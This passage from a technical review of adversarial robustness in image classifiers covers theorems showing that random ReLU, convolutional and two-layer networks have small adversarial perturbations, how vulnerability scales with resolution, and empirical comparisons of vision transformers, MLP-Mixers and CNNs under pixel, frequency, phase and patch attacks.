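Even where the theorem applies, it gives only the rate at which gradients grow. If two architectures both have gradients that grow as $\sqrt d$, but one has gradients five times as large at every resolution, the theorem gives the same result for both.

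### Does the growth survive training?

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues enlarged CIFAR-10 images to 64, 128 and 256 pixels per side by copying pixels, then trained CNNs with the same number of weights at each size. Clean accuracy was the same at every size, but $\|g\|_1$ grew in proportion to $\sqrt d$ and the networks became more vulnerable. Adversarial training with PGD slowed this growth as its strength increased, and stopped it at about the strength where clean accuracy began to fall. The experiment tested only very small changes, up to 0.08% of the pixel range, or a fifth of one step on the 0 to 255 scale.

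Tanay and Griffin had also enlarged images, from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels, and found that fooling a linear support vector machine took the same change per pixel at both sizes. Regularisation probably explains the disagreement. Copied pixels always have equal values in the training images, so gradient descent doesn't correct the random starting weights that respond to differences between the copies. An attacker can exploit those weights by making the copies differ. A support vector machine's penalty on large weights removes these random weights, and strong adversarial training seems to have a similar effect on a CNN.

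Vulnerability also grew with image size on about 80,000 real photographs in 12 classes, which the researchers shrank instead of enlarging. However, networks trained adversarially on the full-size photographs had a better trade-off between accuracy and vulnerability than those trained on the shrunken ones. High resolution therefore isn't harmful if training controls the gradient. The main experiments support the claim that vulnerability grows with image size, but they all used CNNs, so they don't test whether trained networks of different architectures are equally vulnerable.

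### Adversarial examples in random fully connected networks

A large gradient doesn't by itself mean that an adversarial example is close, since scaling up the output enlarges the gradient without moving the decision boundary. For a two-class network that decides by the sign of its output $f(x)$, the distance to the boundary is roughly

$$\frac{|f(x)|}{\|\nabla f(x)\|_2},$$

as long as $f$ is close to linear over that distance. A series of theorems bounds this distance for networks with random weights.

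Daniely and Shacham (2020), in *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from $\ell^2$ Adversarial Perturbations*, studied fully connected ReLU networks with random weights and constant depth. They proved that an input $x$ with $d$ values usually has an adversarial example at an L2 distance of about $\|x\|_2/\sqrt d$, ignoring logarithmic factors, and that many small gradient steps will find it. Their proof requires each layer to be much narrower than the one before.

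Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, removed most of this restriction for networks with two layers. They studied

$$f(x)=\frac{a_1\psi(w_1\cdot x)+\dots+a_m\psi(w_m\cdot x)}{\sqrt m},$$

where $m$ is the number of hidden units, each $a_i$ is randomly 1 or −1, each $w_i$ is a random vector of length about 1, and $\psi$ is the activation function. The input has length $\sqrt d$, which means that its values have a typical size of 1. For smooth activations, three facts settle the matter:

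- The output $f(x)$ has a size of about 1, because it is a sum of $m$ random terms divided by $\sqrt m$.
- The gradient also has a length of about 1.
- The curvature is only about $1/\sqrt d$, so the gradient hardly changes until the input has moved a distance comparable to $\sqrt d$.

A single gradient step of constant length therefore changes the sign of the output. The step's length is about $1/\sqrt d$ of the input's, or 0.26% for a 224 × 224 colour image. Fawzi and colleagues measured about 0.3% for two trained VGG networks on ImageNet. The two figures are close partly by luck, since the theorem does not specify its constants.

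Bubeck and colleagues present this as theoretical confirmation of the linear explanation. For ReLU networks, they could even replace the gradient with the sum of $a_i w_i$ over all units. This sum doesn't depend on the input, so one direction works for most images. The proof covers widths that grow more slowly than exponentially with $d$, except for ReLU networks about as wide as the input. *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (Bartlett et al., 2021) extended the result to any constant depth, as long as no layer is vastly wider than another.

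This left open the possibility that extremely wide networks might be safer. Montanari and Wu ruled it out with a theorem about a single gradient step that holds at any width, as long as the width grows with the input dimension. The theorem also covers a much more general class of activations and the infinitely wide limit, in which a random network becomes a Gaussian process (a random function whose values at any set of inputs follow a joint normal distribution).

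### A limit on how close they can be

De Palma, Kiani and Lloyd (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness Guarantees for Random Deep Neural Networks*, proved a lower bound on the distance to adversarial examples. In infinitely wide random networks, the nearest one is usually at least about $\|x\|_2/\sqrt d$ away, again ignoring logarithmic factors. For fully connected networks, this matches the upper bounds, so the distance is known to scale as $\|x\|_2/\sqrt d$ up to those factors.

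The guarantee also covers convolutional layers, pooling and skip connections. The architecture enters through one factor,

$$\sqrt{\frac{\text{positions in the last feature maps}}{\text{pixels in the image}}}\,,$$

which multiplies the guaranteed distance. If a CNN reduces a 224 × 224 image to 7 × 7 maps before its fully connected layers, the factor is 1/32. This doesn't prove that such a network is easier to fool than one that keeps full resolution, because the true distance may be well above the guarantee.

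De Palma and colleagues also show why random noise rarely changes a network's classification. In a network that keeps full resolution, moving an input by 6% of its length in any direction chosen in advance has at most a 10% chance of meeting a decision boundary. The 6% doesn't shrink as images grow, whereas the relative distance to the nearest adversarial example does.

In their experiments, they attacked random networks, including a small residual network. For each image size, they created 200 copies of the residual network with different random weights and attacked each copy on 10 random images. The median L2 distance stayed about constant as the images grew, and the L-infinity distance fell in proportion to $1/\sqrt d$, as the theory predicts.

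They then trained the same residual network to separate odd digits from even ones, and to separate five CIFAR-10 classes from the other five. For real digits, the adversarial distance was close to that in random networks. For CIFAR-10 images, training reduced it by a factor of about three. Training didn't change the order of magnitude in either case, but a factor of three is larger than most of the differences researchers have measured between architectures, so a theory that ignores constant factors can't determine which architecture is more robust in those comparisons.

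### Random convolutional networks

Proving that adversarial examples exist in random CNNs is harder, because a CNN uses the same weights at every position and so contains much less randomness than a fully connected network of the same size. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (Daniely, 2025) proves it using symmetry. The channel values at each position in the input, such as red, green and blue, form a vector. The random filters of the first layer are equally likely to point in any direction, so rotating the vectors at all positions in the same way does not change the distribution of the network's output.

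Suppose also that every activation is an odd function such as tanh, for which $\sigma(-t)=-\sigma(t)$. Reversing the sign of the input then reverses the sign of the output, so half of all rotated inputs fall on each side of the decision boundary. In high dimensions, almost every rotation lies close to any set that contains half of all rotations, so a slight rotation is enough to change the label. The argument works for any number of layers of any width after the first. Daniely proved a similar result for convolutional ReLU networks of constant depth.

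The proof guarantees an adversarial example within a distance of about $\|x\|_2/\sqrt c$ of the input $x$, where $c$ is the number of input channels, not the number of pixel values. The bound is of no use for colour photographs, which have only three channels. The proof also gives no method for finding the example.

In *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, Daniely and Mehalel (2026) improved on both points. Their network has several convolutional layers that feed into a single output unit connected to every position. They prove that, for any fixed input with values between −1 and 1, a single gradient step of constant length changes the network's answer with probability at least 95%. If most of the values are not close to zero, that length is about $\|x\|_2/\sqrt d$, where $d$ now counts all the input values. This matches the distance for fully connected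 networks and is essentially the smallest possible, since changing the answer of even a random linear classifier takes a step of about this length.

The proof combines three lemmas, each true with high probability for suitable constants $a$ and $C$:

1. The output satisfies $|f(x)|\le a$.
2. The gradient at $x$ has a length of at least $C$.
3. Within a distance of $2a/C$ from $x$, the gradient changes by at most $C/3$.

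By the second and third lemmas, the gradient keeps a length of at least $2C/3$ throughout this neighbourhood. If the output is positive, moving a distance of $2a/C$ down the gradient lowers it by at least

$$\frac{2a}{C}\times\frac{2C}{3}=\frac{4a}{3}.$$

This is more than $a$, so by the first lemma the output must change sign. If the output is negative, the attacker moves up the gradient instead.

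The first lemma follows from standard results on sums of random terms. To prove the second, Daniely and Mehalel write the gradient as a product of matrices, two per layer, and show that no layer shrinks a typical vector by more than a constant factor. Since the number of layers is fixed, the total shrinkage is also at most a constant factor.

The third lemma is the hardest to prove. The change in the gradient is at most a product of three quantities. Two of them stay bounded: how much the slopes of the activations change and how much the convolutions can stretch a vector. The third depends on the largest entry of the gradient, which goes to zero as the number of positions grows, so the product becomes small for large images.

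To bound the stretching, they use the same property of convolutions that Szegedy and colleagues used to calculate Lipschitz constants. A convolution acts on each spatial frequency separately, so a Fourier transform splits its matrix into many small blocks, about one for each position. Standard random matrix theory shows that each block is very unlikely to stretch a vector by more than a constant factor. The probability of failure is so low that all the blocks probably satisfy the bound.

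### What the random-network theorems leave out

The 2026 theorem's assumptions don't fully match CNNs used in practice. It requires smooth activations, which excludes ReLU, though Daniely and Mehalel expect a similar proof to work for ReLU. The number of layers must stay fixed as the images grow, and the number of channels can't rise too steeply from one layer to the next. In every layer, including the input, the number of channels must also grow at least logarithmically with the number of positions, but photographs have three channels at any resolution.

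None of these theorems covers self-attention. Daniely's symmetry argument might partly extend to it, because flipping the sign of the input to a self-attention layer without bias terms also flips the sign of its output, but the position embeddings and GELU activations of a standard ViT break that symmetry. The theoretical case that architecture hardly matters is therefore strongest for fully connected networks and CNNs, and it remains a conjecture for transformers.

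The most important omission in the theory of random networks is training. *Adversarial Robustness is at Odds with Lazy Training* (2022) extends the argument to networks whose weights stay close to their starting values during training, which makes the network almost a linear function of its weights. Montanari and Wu describe a theorem by Vardi and colleagues about fully trained two-layer ReLU networks, but it applies only when the number of training images is at most about $\sqrt d$. For images the size of CIFAR-10's, that limit is about 55, whereas CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images. Bubeck and Sellke's bound covers trained networks of any architecture, but it only limits how smooth they can be and doesn't locate any adversarial examples.

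Adversarial training can move a network's weights far from the random case. The ResNet-50 that Peng and colleagues rebuilt still classified 44% of ImageNet photographs correctly under AutoAttack at 4/255, which allows an L2 change of about 6. Even if random networks are vulnerable whatever their architecture, architectures can still differ in how well training reduces that vulnerability.

### Are adversarial examples unavoidable for any classifier?

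Another group of theorems relies on the concentration of measure rather than on any property of networks. In many high-dimensional spaces, almost every point lies close to any set that fills half the space. Gilmer and colleagues applied this to an artificial task with two classes of points on concentric spheres. If a classifier makes errors on even a small part of a sphere, most of the points it classifies correctly lie close to one of those errors.

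Shafahi and colleagues proved a more general result, which Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues restate in corrected form. Treat an image as a point in a cube with $n$ dimensions, where each pixel value lies between 0 and 1. Suppose that the density of a class is nowhere higher than $U$, and that the classifier assigns less than half of the cube to that class. Then the share of the class that the classifier gets wrong, or that has an adversarial example within an L2 distance of $\epsilon$, is at least

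$$1-U\,\frac{e^{-\pi\epsilon^2}}{2\pi\epsilon}.$$

If each of ten classes is spread evenly over a tenth of the cube, then $U=10$. The share is at least 93% for $\epsilon=1$ and 99.9% for $\epsilon=1.5$. The formula doesn't contain $n$, so the same $\epsilon$ means a smaller change per pixel as images grow. For a 224 × 224 colour image, an L2 distance of 1.5 is an average change of about 1/255 per value.

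The theorem applies to every classifier, including a person, so no architecture could help if natural images met its conditions. But people don't change their answer when pixel values move by 1/255, which suggests that natural images aren't spread through the cube the way the theorem requires.

Pal and colleagues turned this objection into a precise condition. They call a class localised if almost all of its images lie in a region whose volume shrinks exponentially with $n$. Its density $U$ must then grow exponentially, so the formula above no longer guarantees anything. They prove that a robust classifier can exist only if at least one class is localised. Localisation alone isn't sufficient, because two localised classes can still lie very close together, but a robust classifier exists if the classes are also well separated.

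In June 2026, Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues tested whether real images are localised, using photographs of vegetable seeds, photographs of food and pictures from ten image generators. For each class, they measured the volume of the smallest box that contained all its images and had sides aligned with the directions in which the images varied most. They wrote the volume as $e^{-\lambda n}$, so a positive $\lambda$ indicates localisation. At 32 × 32 pixels, the average $\lambda$ for each collection was between 0.80 and 1.28.

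With $\lambda=0.80$, the formula gives no guarantee until the typical change per pixel value reaches about half of the full range, which is enough to turn any image grey. Real attacks needed changes of around 1% of the range or less, so the theorem, although correct, doesn't explain adversarial examples in these images.

The measured $\lambda$ also rose with resolution, to 2.91 for the seed photographs at 96 × 96 pixels. This rise is less certain than the result at 32 × 32 because each class had only about 30,000 images, most of them altered copies of a few hundred originals, in a space of 27,648 dimensions. With so few images per dimension, the box will look thinner in some directions than the class really is.

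### Attacks at different resolutions

If localised classes allow robust classifiers, higher resolution need not make networks easier to fool, and Simon-Gabriel and colleagues had argued that it should help. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues found that in practice it made networks easier to fool. They trained 192 networks, one for each combination of four architectures, four training or defence methods, four resolutions and the three image collections. As resolution rose from 64 × 64 to 400 × 400 pixels, the mean squared change needed to fool the most robust network at each resolution on 90% of the images fell by a factor of about 6 for food and more than 20 for the generated pictures.

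The theory of random networks predicts a constant L2 distance. Since the number of pixel values rises by a factor of 39 between these resolutions, the mean squared change should fall by the same factor in every architecture. The table gives the actual factors for networks with standard training. MobileNet, ResNet-50 and EfficientNet are CNNs, and the last network is a small fully connected classifier on top of CLIP, a pretrained vision transformer with fixed weights.

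| Network | Food photographs | Generated pictures |
|---|---|---|
| MobileNet | 28 | 92 |
| ResNet-50 | 8 | 132 |
| EfficientNet | 14 | 8 |
| CLIP with a small classifier | 7 | 26 |

Every factor is above 1, so attacks needed smaller changes per pixel at the higher resolution in all eight cases, as the theory predicts. But the factors range from 7 to 132, don't cluster around 39, and depend heavily on the network and the task. On the generated pictures, for example, the effect of resolution was about sixteen times as strong for ResNet-50 as for EfficientNet.

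The transformer's results are difficult to interpret because CLIP resizes every image to 224 × 224 pixels, so the network's input dimension never changed and only the attacker worked at different resolutions. The CNNs did process images of different sizes, but larger photographs also contain fine detail that shrinking destroys. A network trained on them can learn to rely on that detail, which a small perturbation can alter. This matters most for the generated pictures, which the networks had to match to their generators, probably from faint traces. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the trend comes from geometry and the data or from the networks' architecture.

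The ranking of architectures also changed with the task. An adversarially trained ResNet-50 was the most robust network on the food photographs at every resolution and on the seed photographs at all but the lowest. On the generated pictures, MobileNet was the most robust at the two lower resolutions, EfficientNet at 256 × 256, and CLIP with JPEG-compressed input at 400 × 400.

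## First tests of vision transformers

Theorems about random networks don't cover self-attention, so the first evidence on vision transformers (ViTs) came from attacks on trained models. Within a year of the ViT's introduction in 2020, several groups had attacked ViTs and convolutional networks (CNNs). Some concluded that transformers were clearly more robust, and others found no difference. Most used networks that other people had trained, and the training recipes and data differed between networks.

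### An advantage at very small budgets

In *On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers*, Shao, Shi and colleagues (2021) attacked about twenty public ImageNet models, none of them adversarially trained. The original ViTs had been pretrained on 14 million images, while most of the CNNs had been trained only on ImageNet's 1.3 million. The researchers mainly used 40-step PGD and AutoAttack, on 1,000 test images. The smallest L-infinity budget was 0.001, about a quarter of one step on the 0 to 255 scale. The table shows some of the results.

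| Network | Clean accuracy | PGD, 0.001 | AutoAttack, 0.001 | AutoAttack, 0.003 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S/16 | 77.6% | 55.4% | 48.1% | 6.0% |
| ViT-B/16 | 75.7% | 48.9% | 39.8% | 5.4% |
| MLP-Mixer-B/16 | 73.8% | 41.9% | 34.5% | 3.8% |
| T2T-ViT-24 | 82.2% | 47.7% | 20.8% | 0.3% |
| T2T-ViT-14 | 80.1% | 37.1% | 12.9% | 0.1% |
| Swin-S | 81.8% | 40.0% | 7.9% | 0.1% |
| SEResNet50 | 75.7% | 35.4% | 21.6% | 0.6% |
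| ConvNeXt-S | 82.7% | 42.4% | 15.9% | 0.0% |
| ResNet-18 | 70.0% | 24.9% | 14.3% | 0.4% |
| ResNet50-32x4d | 77.6% | 28.2% | 13.2% | 0.2% |

T2T-ViT merges neighbouring patches in several stages before the transformer layers, and Swin restricts self-attention to small windows of the image. SEResNet50 is a ResNet with squeeze-and-excitation blocks, and ConvNeXt is a CNN with several design choices taken from transformers.

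Under AutoAttack with a perturbation budget of 0.001, the two plain ViTs and the Mixer kept far more accuracy than the CNNs, so a weak attack doesn't easily explain the gap. But the advantage exists only at tiny budgets. At 0.003, which is less than one step in pixel value, ViT-S/16's accuracy fell to 6.0%, and at 0.01 AutoAttack reduced the accuracy of every model in the table to zero.

PGD alone would have given a misleading ranking of the other transformers. Swin-S was 15 points more accurate than ResNet-18 under PGD but 6 points less accurate under AutoAttack. T2T-ViT-14 was also well above ResNet-18 under PGD but slightly below it under AutoAttack. Because these two transformers did no better than an ordinary ResNet under the stronger attack, even this study does not support the general claim that transformers are more robust than CNNs.

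### How much of the gap comes from training?

Shao and colleagues argue that a mixed network is more robust when a larger proportion of its blocks are transformer blocks. Their example is T2T-ViT, whose robust accuracy rose from 12.9% with 14 transformer blocks to 20.8% with 24. However, the larger model also has wider layers (512 features instead of 384) and more weights (64 million instead of 22 million). In plain ViTs, more blocks didn't consistently help. ViT-S/16, which has 8 blocks in this version, was more robust than ViT-B/16 with 12, and ViT-L/16 with 24 scored 46.6%.

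Other results in the same paper show how much training matters. Four of the models share essentially the same architecture, a ViT-B/16 with about 87 million weights:

| Training of ViT-B/16 | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack, 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet only, with heavy data augmentation (DeiT) | 81.3% | 20.4% |
| Pretraining on 14 million images, then ImageNet | 75.7% | 39.8% |
| DeiT with a CNN as teacher | 81.8% | 42.7% |
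| ImageNet only, with sharpness-aware minimisation | 76.7% | 59.8% |

Sharpness-aware minimisation looks for weights whose loss stays low when the weights change slightly. The best and worst of these four models are 39 points apart, compared with 27 points between the pretrained ViT-B/16 and ResNet50-32x4d. The worst is also slightly less robust than SEResNet50, a CNN with a third as many weights.

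Shao and colleagues deliberately chose separately tuned models because one shared recipe could favour some architectures over others. They also rule out extra data as a general explanation, since two CNNs pretrained on 100 million and 940 million images scored only 6.5% and 8.1%. These scores are good evidence that more data doesn't make a CNN robust, but they don't separate the effect of the ViT's architecture from the effects of its optimiser, augmentation and regularisation. The four ViT-B/16 models suggest that these training choices matter a great deal.

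### Certified accuracy with added noise

The same researchers also compared certified accuracy, which doesn't depend on finding a good attack. Their method, denoised randomised smoothing, adds Gaussian noise to an image many times, cleans each copy with a separate denoising network and takes the classifier's most frequent answer. If the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$, and the two most frequent classes have probabilities $p_A$ and $p_B$, no change with an L2 length below

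$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big)$$

can alter that answer, where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With $\sigma=0.25$, $p_A=0.9$ and $p_B=0.1$, the guaranteed radius is about 0.32.

At a radius of 0.5, certified accuracy was 39.7% for ViT-S/16, 34.8% for ConvNeXt-S and 26.8% for ResNet-50. The guarantee applies to the noise, denoiser and classifier together, not just the classifier. Shao and colleagues found it harder to train a denoiser for the ResNets, which classified about 48% of the noisy, denoised images correctly, compared with 65% for ViT-S/16. Most of the gap in certified accuracy therefore comes from accuracy on denoised images rather than from wider margins around correctly classified images.

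### MLP-Mixer between the two

The Mixer processes patches as a ViT does but has no self-attention, so it can help show whether patches or self-attention matters. *Adversarial Robustness Comparison of Vision Transformer and MLP-Mixer to CNNs* (Benz, Ham and colleagues, 2021) compared all three designs on images from a 2017 competition on adversarial attacks. It used 20-step PGD and the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest L2 change that causes a misclassification. The error rates below include images that a network misclassified before the attack.

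| Network and training data | No attack | PGD, 0.1/255 | PGD, 0.3/255 | PGD, 1/255 | Smallest L2 change found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16, pretrained on 14 million images | 9.3% | 22.6% | 63.6% | 97.5% | 0.468 |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet only | 14.4% | 29.2% | 68.3% | 96.8% | 0.408 |
| ViT-L/16, ImageNet only | 20.8% | 44.9% | 77.0% | 97.1% | 0.335 |
| Mixer-B/16, ImageNet only | 13.8% | 29.5% | 63.4% | 96.2% | 0.375 |
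| Mixer-L/16, ImageNet only | 20.0% | 41.1% | 67.3% | 92.1% | 0.297 |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet only | 16.3% | 46.1% | 90.0% | 99.9% | 0.302 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet only | 7.0% | 35.8% | 86.3% | 99.5% | 0.371 |

At 0.3/255, ViTs and Mixers had clearly lower error rates than the ResNets, including the models trained only on ImageNet. Since the Mixers did about as well as the ViTs here, self-attention can't be necessary for the advantage.

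Benz and colleagues report that the ranking partly reverses at a perturbation limit of 0.1/255, where Mixer-L/16 has a higher error rate than ResNet-50. The reversal comes from Mixer-L/16's lower accuracy on clean images. Of the images each network classified correctly before the attack, PGD caused Mixer-L/16 to misclassify about 26% and ResNet-50 about 31%.

The L2 results are much less favourable to the new designs. With ImageNet training only, ViT-B/16 took a 10% larger change to fool than ResNet-50, and Mixer-B/16 took almost the same change as ResNet-50. The larger ViT and Mixer took smaller changes than ResNet-50, but their averages could be low partly because they misclassified some clean images, if those images count as needing no change.

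Attacks without access to gradients made the gap look far wider. The Boundary Attack uses only the label that a network outputs. It starts from an image that the network already misclassifies and gradually moves it closer to the original. The changes it found had an average length of 7.4 for the pretrained ViT-L/16 and 1.7 for ResNet-50, a ratio of more than four. The Carlini–Wagner attack found changes of 0.459 and 0.371 for the same networks, a ratio of only 1.2. Both attacks give upper bounds on the smallest change that causes a misclassification, and for the ViT the Boundary Attack's bound was sixteen times the Carlini–Wagner bound. The Boundary Attack's results therefore reflect the difficulty of searching without gradients more than the distance to the ViT's nearest adversarial examples.

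In one test, Mixers did badly against universal perturbations, single patterns that each fool a network on most images they are added to. With the perturbation limited to 10/255, patterns computed for any of the eight models tested gave both Mixers an error rate above 95%, while patterns computed for ResNets gave the ViTs error rates of 12% to 14%. Benz and colleagues had no clear explanation. The result is puzzling because perturbations computed for ResNet-50 separately for each image gave Mixer-B/16 an error rate of only 28%, even with a larger limit of 16/255. The Mixers' error rate also hardly depended on which model the pattern was computed for, so it would be worth checking whether random noise of the same size does similar damage.

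### Why other studies found no difference

Two other studies from 2021 concluded that transformers and CNNs were about equally vulnerable. *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers in the Spectral Perspective* (Kim, Kim and Lee, 2022) reports that Mahmood and colleagues found no advantage for ViTs over ResNets under white-box attacks, including FGSM, PGD and Carlini–Wagner. Bhojanapalli and colleagues found the two families similarly vulnerable to natural and adversarial changes. In their tests, larger models and larger training sets improved robustness.

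Kim and colleagues point out that both groups considered only a limited range of attack strengths, which can determine the result. In the experiments by Benz and colleagues, PGD at a strength of 0.3/255 caused an error rate of 86% for ResNet-50 and 64% for the pretrained ViT-B/16. At 1/255, the rates were 99.5% and 97.5%. Researchers who started at 1/255 would reasonably have reported no difference and missed the large one at 0.3/255.

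Kim and colleagues found the same pattern when they measured the strength of an attack by its peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR). For pixel values between 0 and 1 and a perturbation $\delta$ of an image with $d$ values,

$$\mathrm{PSNR}=-10\,\log_{10}\!\left(\frac{\|\delta\|_2^2}{d}\right),$$

so a higher figure means a smaller change. A typical change of 1% of the pixel range, or 2.55/255, gives 40 decibels. Under FGSM, a small DeiT was more robust than two ResNets above 40 decibels but no better at 30 to 35.

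The two conclusions are therefore compatible. Many ViTs with standard training can withstand slightly larger perturbations than common CNNs, but neither family has useful robustness at the budgets used to test adversarially trained models.

### The frequency account

The most popular explanation for the transformers' advantage is that they rely less on fine detail. A ViT lacks the small filters that bias a CNN towards high-frequency patterns.

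Shao and colleagues tested sensitivity to different frequencies by making ordinary PGD perturbations and then removing part of their frequency range. At a budget of 0.01, the high-frequency part alone reduced the accuracy of ResNet50-32x4d to 3.3% and that of ViT-B/16 to 33.4%. The low-frequency part alone reduced accuracy to 59.0% for the ResNet and 55.8% for the ViT. The ViT was thus much less sensitive to the high frequencies and slightly more sensitive to the low ones.

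Adding components that learn local detail made vision transformers less robust. When a ResNet supplied the input to ViT-B/16, clean accuracy rose from 75.7% to 84.0%, but accuracy fell from 33.4% to 7.3% under the high-frequency perturbations and from 39.8% to 27.7% under AutoAttack at 0.001. Since the transformer layers stayed the same size, this is some of the best evidence that how a network first processes the image affects its robustness, although the two models were trained separately.

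Benz and colleagues filtered the images instead of the perturbations. Removing high frequencies reduced the accuracy of CNNs more than that of ViTs, while removing low frequencies hurt the ViTs most. The Mixers followed the CNNs' pattern, yet PGD at 0.3/255 fooled them no more often than it fooled the ViTs. Shao and colleagues also found that a Mixer was highly sensitive to high-frequency perturbations, with an accuracy of 6.7% at 0.01. Reliance on low frequencies therefore can't be the only source of robustness at small budgets.

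A toy experiment by Benz and colleagues supports a different explanation, shift invariance. They trained three small networks to distinguish a vertical black stripe from a horizontal one in the centre of a grey image. The Carlini–Wagner attack needed an L2 change of 12.6 to fool the CNN, 25.1 for the fully connected network and 27.8 for the ViT. The perturbation for the CNN was stripes repeated across the whole image, while the one for the fully connected network was mainly a single stripe in the centre. A CNN that recognises a stripe anywhere gives an attacker more places to add evidence for the wrong class. The experiment illustrates this mechanism, but it used only two images, so it can't show how much the mechanism matters for photographs.

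### Perturbing phase instead of pixels

Filtering an existing perturbation is a weak test of sensitivity to low frequencies. PGD chooses the whole perturbation at once, so the low-frequency part that remains after filtering isn't the most harmful low-frequency change. Kim and colleagues instead optimised the attack directly in terms of frequency.

A Fourier transform represents an image $X$ as a sum of waves, each with a magnitude (its strength) and a phase (its position):

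$$\mathcal F\{X\}=M\,e^{j\phi}.$$

Kim and colleagues attacked either the magnitudes $M$, the phases $\phi$ or the pixels. In each case they minimised

$$\lambda\,\|X'-X\|_2-L(X',y),$$

where $X'$ is the altered image and a larger $\lambda$ keeps the change smaller. They attacked two ResNets trained on ImageNet, along with several transformers, most of them pretrained on the larger ImageNet-21k set.

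Whether the transformers or the ResNets were more robust depended partly on whether the attack changed the image's pixels, magnitude or phase. When attacks succeeded often, the transformers were at least as robust as the ResNets to pixel attacks but more vulnerable to magnitude and phase attacks. For changes smaller than about 45 to 50 decibels, the plain ViTs and DeiT were about as robust as the ResNets to magnitude and phase attacks, and all the transformers were more robust to pixel attacks. The phase attack distorted mostly low frequencies in transformers and high frequencies in ResNet-50, as the frequency account predicts.

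Another experiment combined the phases of one image with the magnitudes of another. ViT-B/16 assigned 33.9% of these hybrids to the class of the image that supplied the phases, while ResNet-50 did so for only 2.0%. Phase carries most of the information about where edges and shapes lie, so a network that relies heavily on it may use more of the information that people use, but an attacker can also target phase specifically.

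The phase attack's greater success against ViTs also shows that the pixel attack missed adversarial examples it could have found. Any image that a phase attack produces differs from the original by some pixel change, which a pixel attack could also have made. At the same PSNR, a perfect pixel attack would therefore do at least as well as a phase attack.

Kim and colleagues found a likely reason. As they moved an image in a straight line towards its adversarial copy, a ViT's internal features changed direction sharply for pixel attacks but moved steadily for phase attacks. These sharp changes probably send gradient steps on pixels in the wrong direction. The finding suggests that a single pixel attack can overstate the robustness of ViTs in particular. It doesn't overturn the AutoAttack results of Shao and colleagues, which come from several stronger attacks under a different norm.

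Training also affected which attack worked best. A small DeiT trained with a CNN as its teacher was most vulnerable to pixel attacks, like a ResNet. Trained without the teacher, the same architecture was more vulnerable to phase attacks, like the other transformers. The frequencies a transformer relies on therefore depend partly on its training.

### Do low-frequency features predict robustness?

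*Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks*, a doctoral thesis (Luo, 2025), compares the frequencies that published ImageNet models use. The method divides an image's frequencies into eight bands and tests the classifier on every combination of them. Each band's Shapley value is the average improvement in the log-probability of the right class when that band is added to a combination of the others. A final score gives the lowest band a weight of 1 and each higher band three quarters of the weight of the band below it.

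Three transformers (a ViT, a Swin and a MaxViT) had similar scores, higher than those of most CNNs. EfficientNet, a CNN whose basic layout came from an automated search, scored about as well as the transformers. Luo concludes that transformers tend to use more robust features than CNNs.

The finding about frequencies fits the earlier studies, but the conclusion about robustness assumes that low-frequency features are the robust ones. Luo tested this and found that the scores correlated with the damage that FGSM and PGD did to each model. However, those attacks had budgets of 0.1 to 0.2, or roughly 25/255 to 51/255, and Luo had chosen the weighting of the bands because it correlated best with robustness. Swin is a counterexample at small budgets. In the experiments by Shao and colleagues, the base-size Swin had an accuracy of 2.4% under AutoAttack at 0.001, compared with 14.3% for ResNet-18.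 Although the two studies may have used different weights for Swin, a preference for low frequencies doesn't guarantee robustness to a strong attack.

### Attacks on a few patches

An attacker who knows the target is a transformer can also exploit how it divides the image into patches. Patch-Fool, which Fu and colleagues introduced in 2022, concentrates the whole perturbation on single patches. Gu and colleagues applied an earlier localised attack to transformers in the same year.

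Self-attention gives a single patch unusual influence. If all 196 patches of an image match a query equally well, each receives 1/196 of the attention, or about 0.5%. The weights depend exponentially on the match scores, so raising one patch's score by 5.3 gives it

$$\frac{e^{5.3}}{e^{5.3}+195}\approx 51\%$$

of the attention. An altered patch that matches many queries can therefore dominate the vectors of distant patches within one layer. In a CNN, the same alteration affects only nearby positions in the early layers and spreads gradually.

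Kim and colleagues count these attacks among the evidence that transformers are not more robust than CNNs, because localised changes remove transformers' advantage against faint changes spread over the image. The threat model is quite different, though. A 16 × 16 patch has 768 colour values, and changing each by half its range gives a perturbation with an L2 length of about 14. Changing every value in a 224 × 224 image by up to 4/255 gives a length of at most about 6. Kim and colleagues note that successful patch changes are usually visible. An attack designed around self-attention should also be compared with an attack equally well adapted to CNNs. Otherwise, the ranking partly reflects the effort put into each attack.

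The robustness gap between vision transformers and convolutional networks can nearly disappear under a different kind of attack. Shao and colleagues tried one that slightly deforms the image instead of adding a perturbation to its pixels. Accuracy fell to 12.4% for ViT-S/16 and 11.8% for ResNet-18.

### Transfer between transformers and CNNs

Benz and colleagues measured transfer with a seven-step version of FGSM at 16/255. The table gives each target network's error rate on examples made for each source network.

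| Source | Target ViT-B/16 | Target Mixer-B/16 | Target ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 100% | 48.8% | 31.7% |
| Mixer-B/16 | 33.9% | 100% | 32.0% |
| ResNet-50 | 17.7% | 28.4% | 100% |

Transfer within a family was much stronger. Examples made for ViT-B/16 raised ViT-L/16's error rate to 84.7%, and those made for ResNet-50 raised ResNet-18's to 80.6%. The error rates between families are even lower if we exclude images that the target model already misclassified. ViT-B/16 misclassified 9.3% of the original images, so the ResNet-50 examples fooled it on only about 9% of the images it had classified correctly. The ViT-B/16 examples fooled ResNet-50 on about 27%.

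Low transfer shows that the changes that fool a ResNet are mostly not in directions that fool a ViT. This limits how far the linear explanation of transfer applies, since it predicts that networks trained on the same task will learn similar weights. Low transfer can also help a defender. Shao and colleagues cite Mahmood and colleagues' finding that a simple ensemble of CNNs and transformers defended effectively against black-box attacks.

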